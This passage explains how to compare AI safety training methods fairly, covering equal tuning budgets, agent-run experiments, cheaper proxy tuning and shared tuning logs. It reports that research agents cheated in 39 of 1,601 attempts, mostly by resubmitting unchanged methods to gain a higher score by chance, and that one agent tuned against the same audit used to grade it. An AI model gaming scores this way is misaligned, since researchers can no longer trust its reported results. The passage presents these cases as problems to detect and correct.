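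Agents could also make comparisons fairer. The refusal team could give the same agent the same number of hours on each method, and the logs would record every attempt, including the early experiments that human inventors rarely count. The team would need to check the logs for cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Scoring the winners again on new data removes most of the benefit of resubmitting.

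Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. If one agent tunes all the methods and also writes the test, any mistaken idea it has of what counts as safe could affect every result, so people should design the test separately.

### When equal tuning costs too much

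Nobody can afford to train a frontier model from scratch 480 times, but safety training can be much cheaper. In an early test, Chen's team had an agent improve the training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the winning one used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The agent had tuned against this kind of audit, so the 65% may be too high, but the test shows that dozens of trials on a large model can be feasible. Methods that need long reinforcement learning runs would cost far more.

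Where a full search takes too much compute, the team running the comparison can tune each method on small models and run only the best settings on the large one. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But they compared each method against no extra training, so this doesn't show that a ranking of methods would carry over. Gorbatovski's team found gaps between preference-training methods on its larger Llama model that barely showed on the smaller one. The team running the comparison should at least try higher and lower learning rates for each method on the large model.

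Shorter tuning runs save money in a similar way. Akhtar's team tuned its language models for 1,000 steps, then trained the winners for 5,000. Short runs can favor settings that produce fast early learning but worse results later.

Comparing fewer methods also reduces the number of runs. The refusal team could try ten configurations of each method, drop the two weakest methods, and give each of the other two its remaining 20 configurations and ten final runs. This takes 100 runs per model instead of 160. But the team might drop a method that needs many trials to reach its best settings. If the team can fully tune only one method, it should choose the strongest baseline, so that a win for the new method is still evidence that it is better.

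Sharing tuning logs would divide the work of tuning among laboratories. If a log listed every configuration, its seed and its scores, later researchers could reuse the baseline's trials. They could do so only with the same base model, training data, prompts and judge, although released model weights would let them run new tests. Beyer and colleagues point out that when papers use different subsets of a benchmark, later researchers have to rerun the baselines, so a team that saves compute by using a subset can increase the total used across the field. A shared test set also becomes less informative with repeated use, because researchers learn which methods do well on it, so the maintainers would have to add new prompts regularly.
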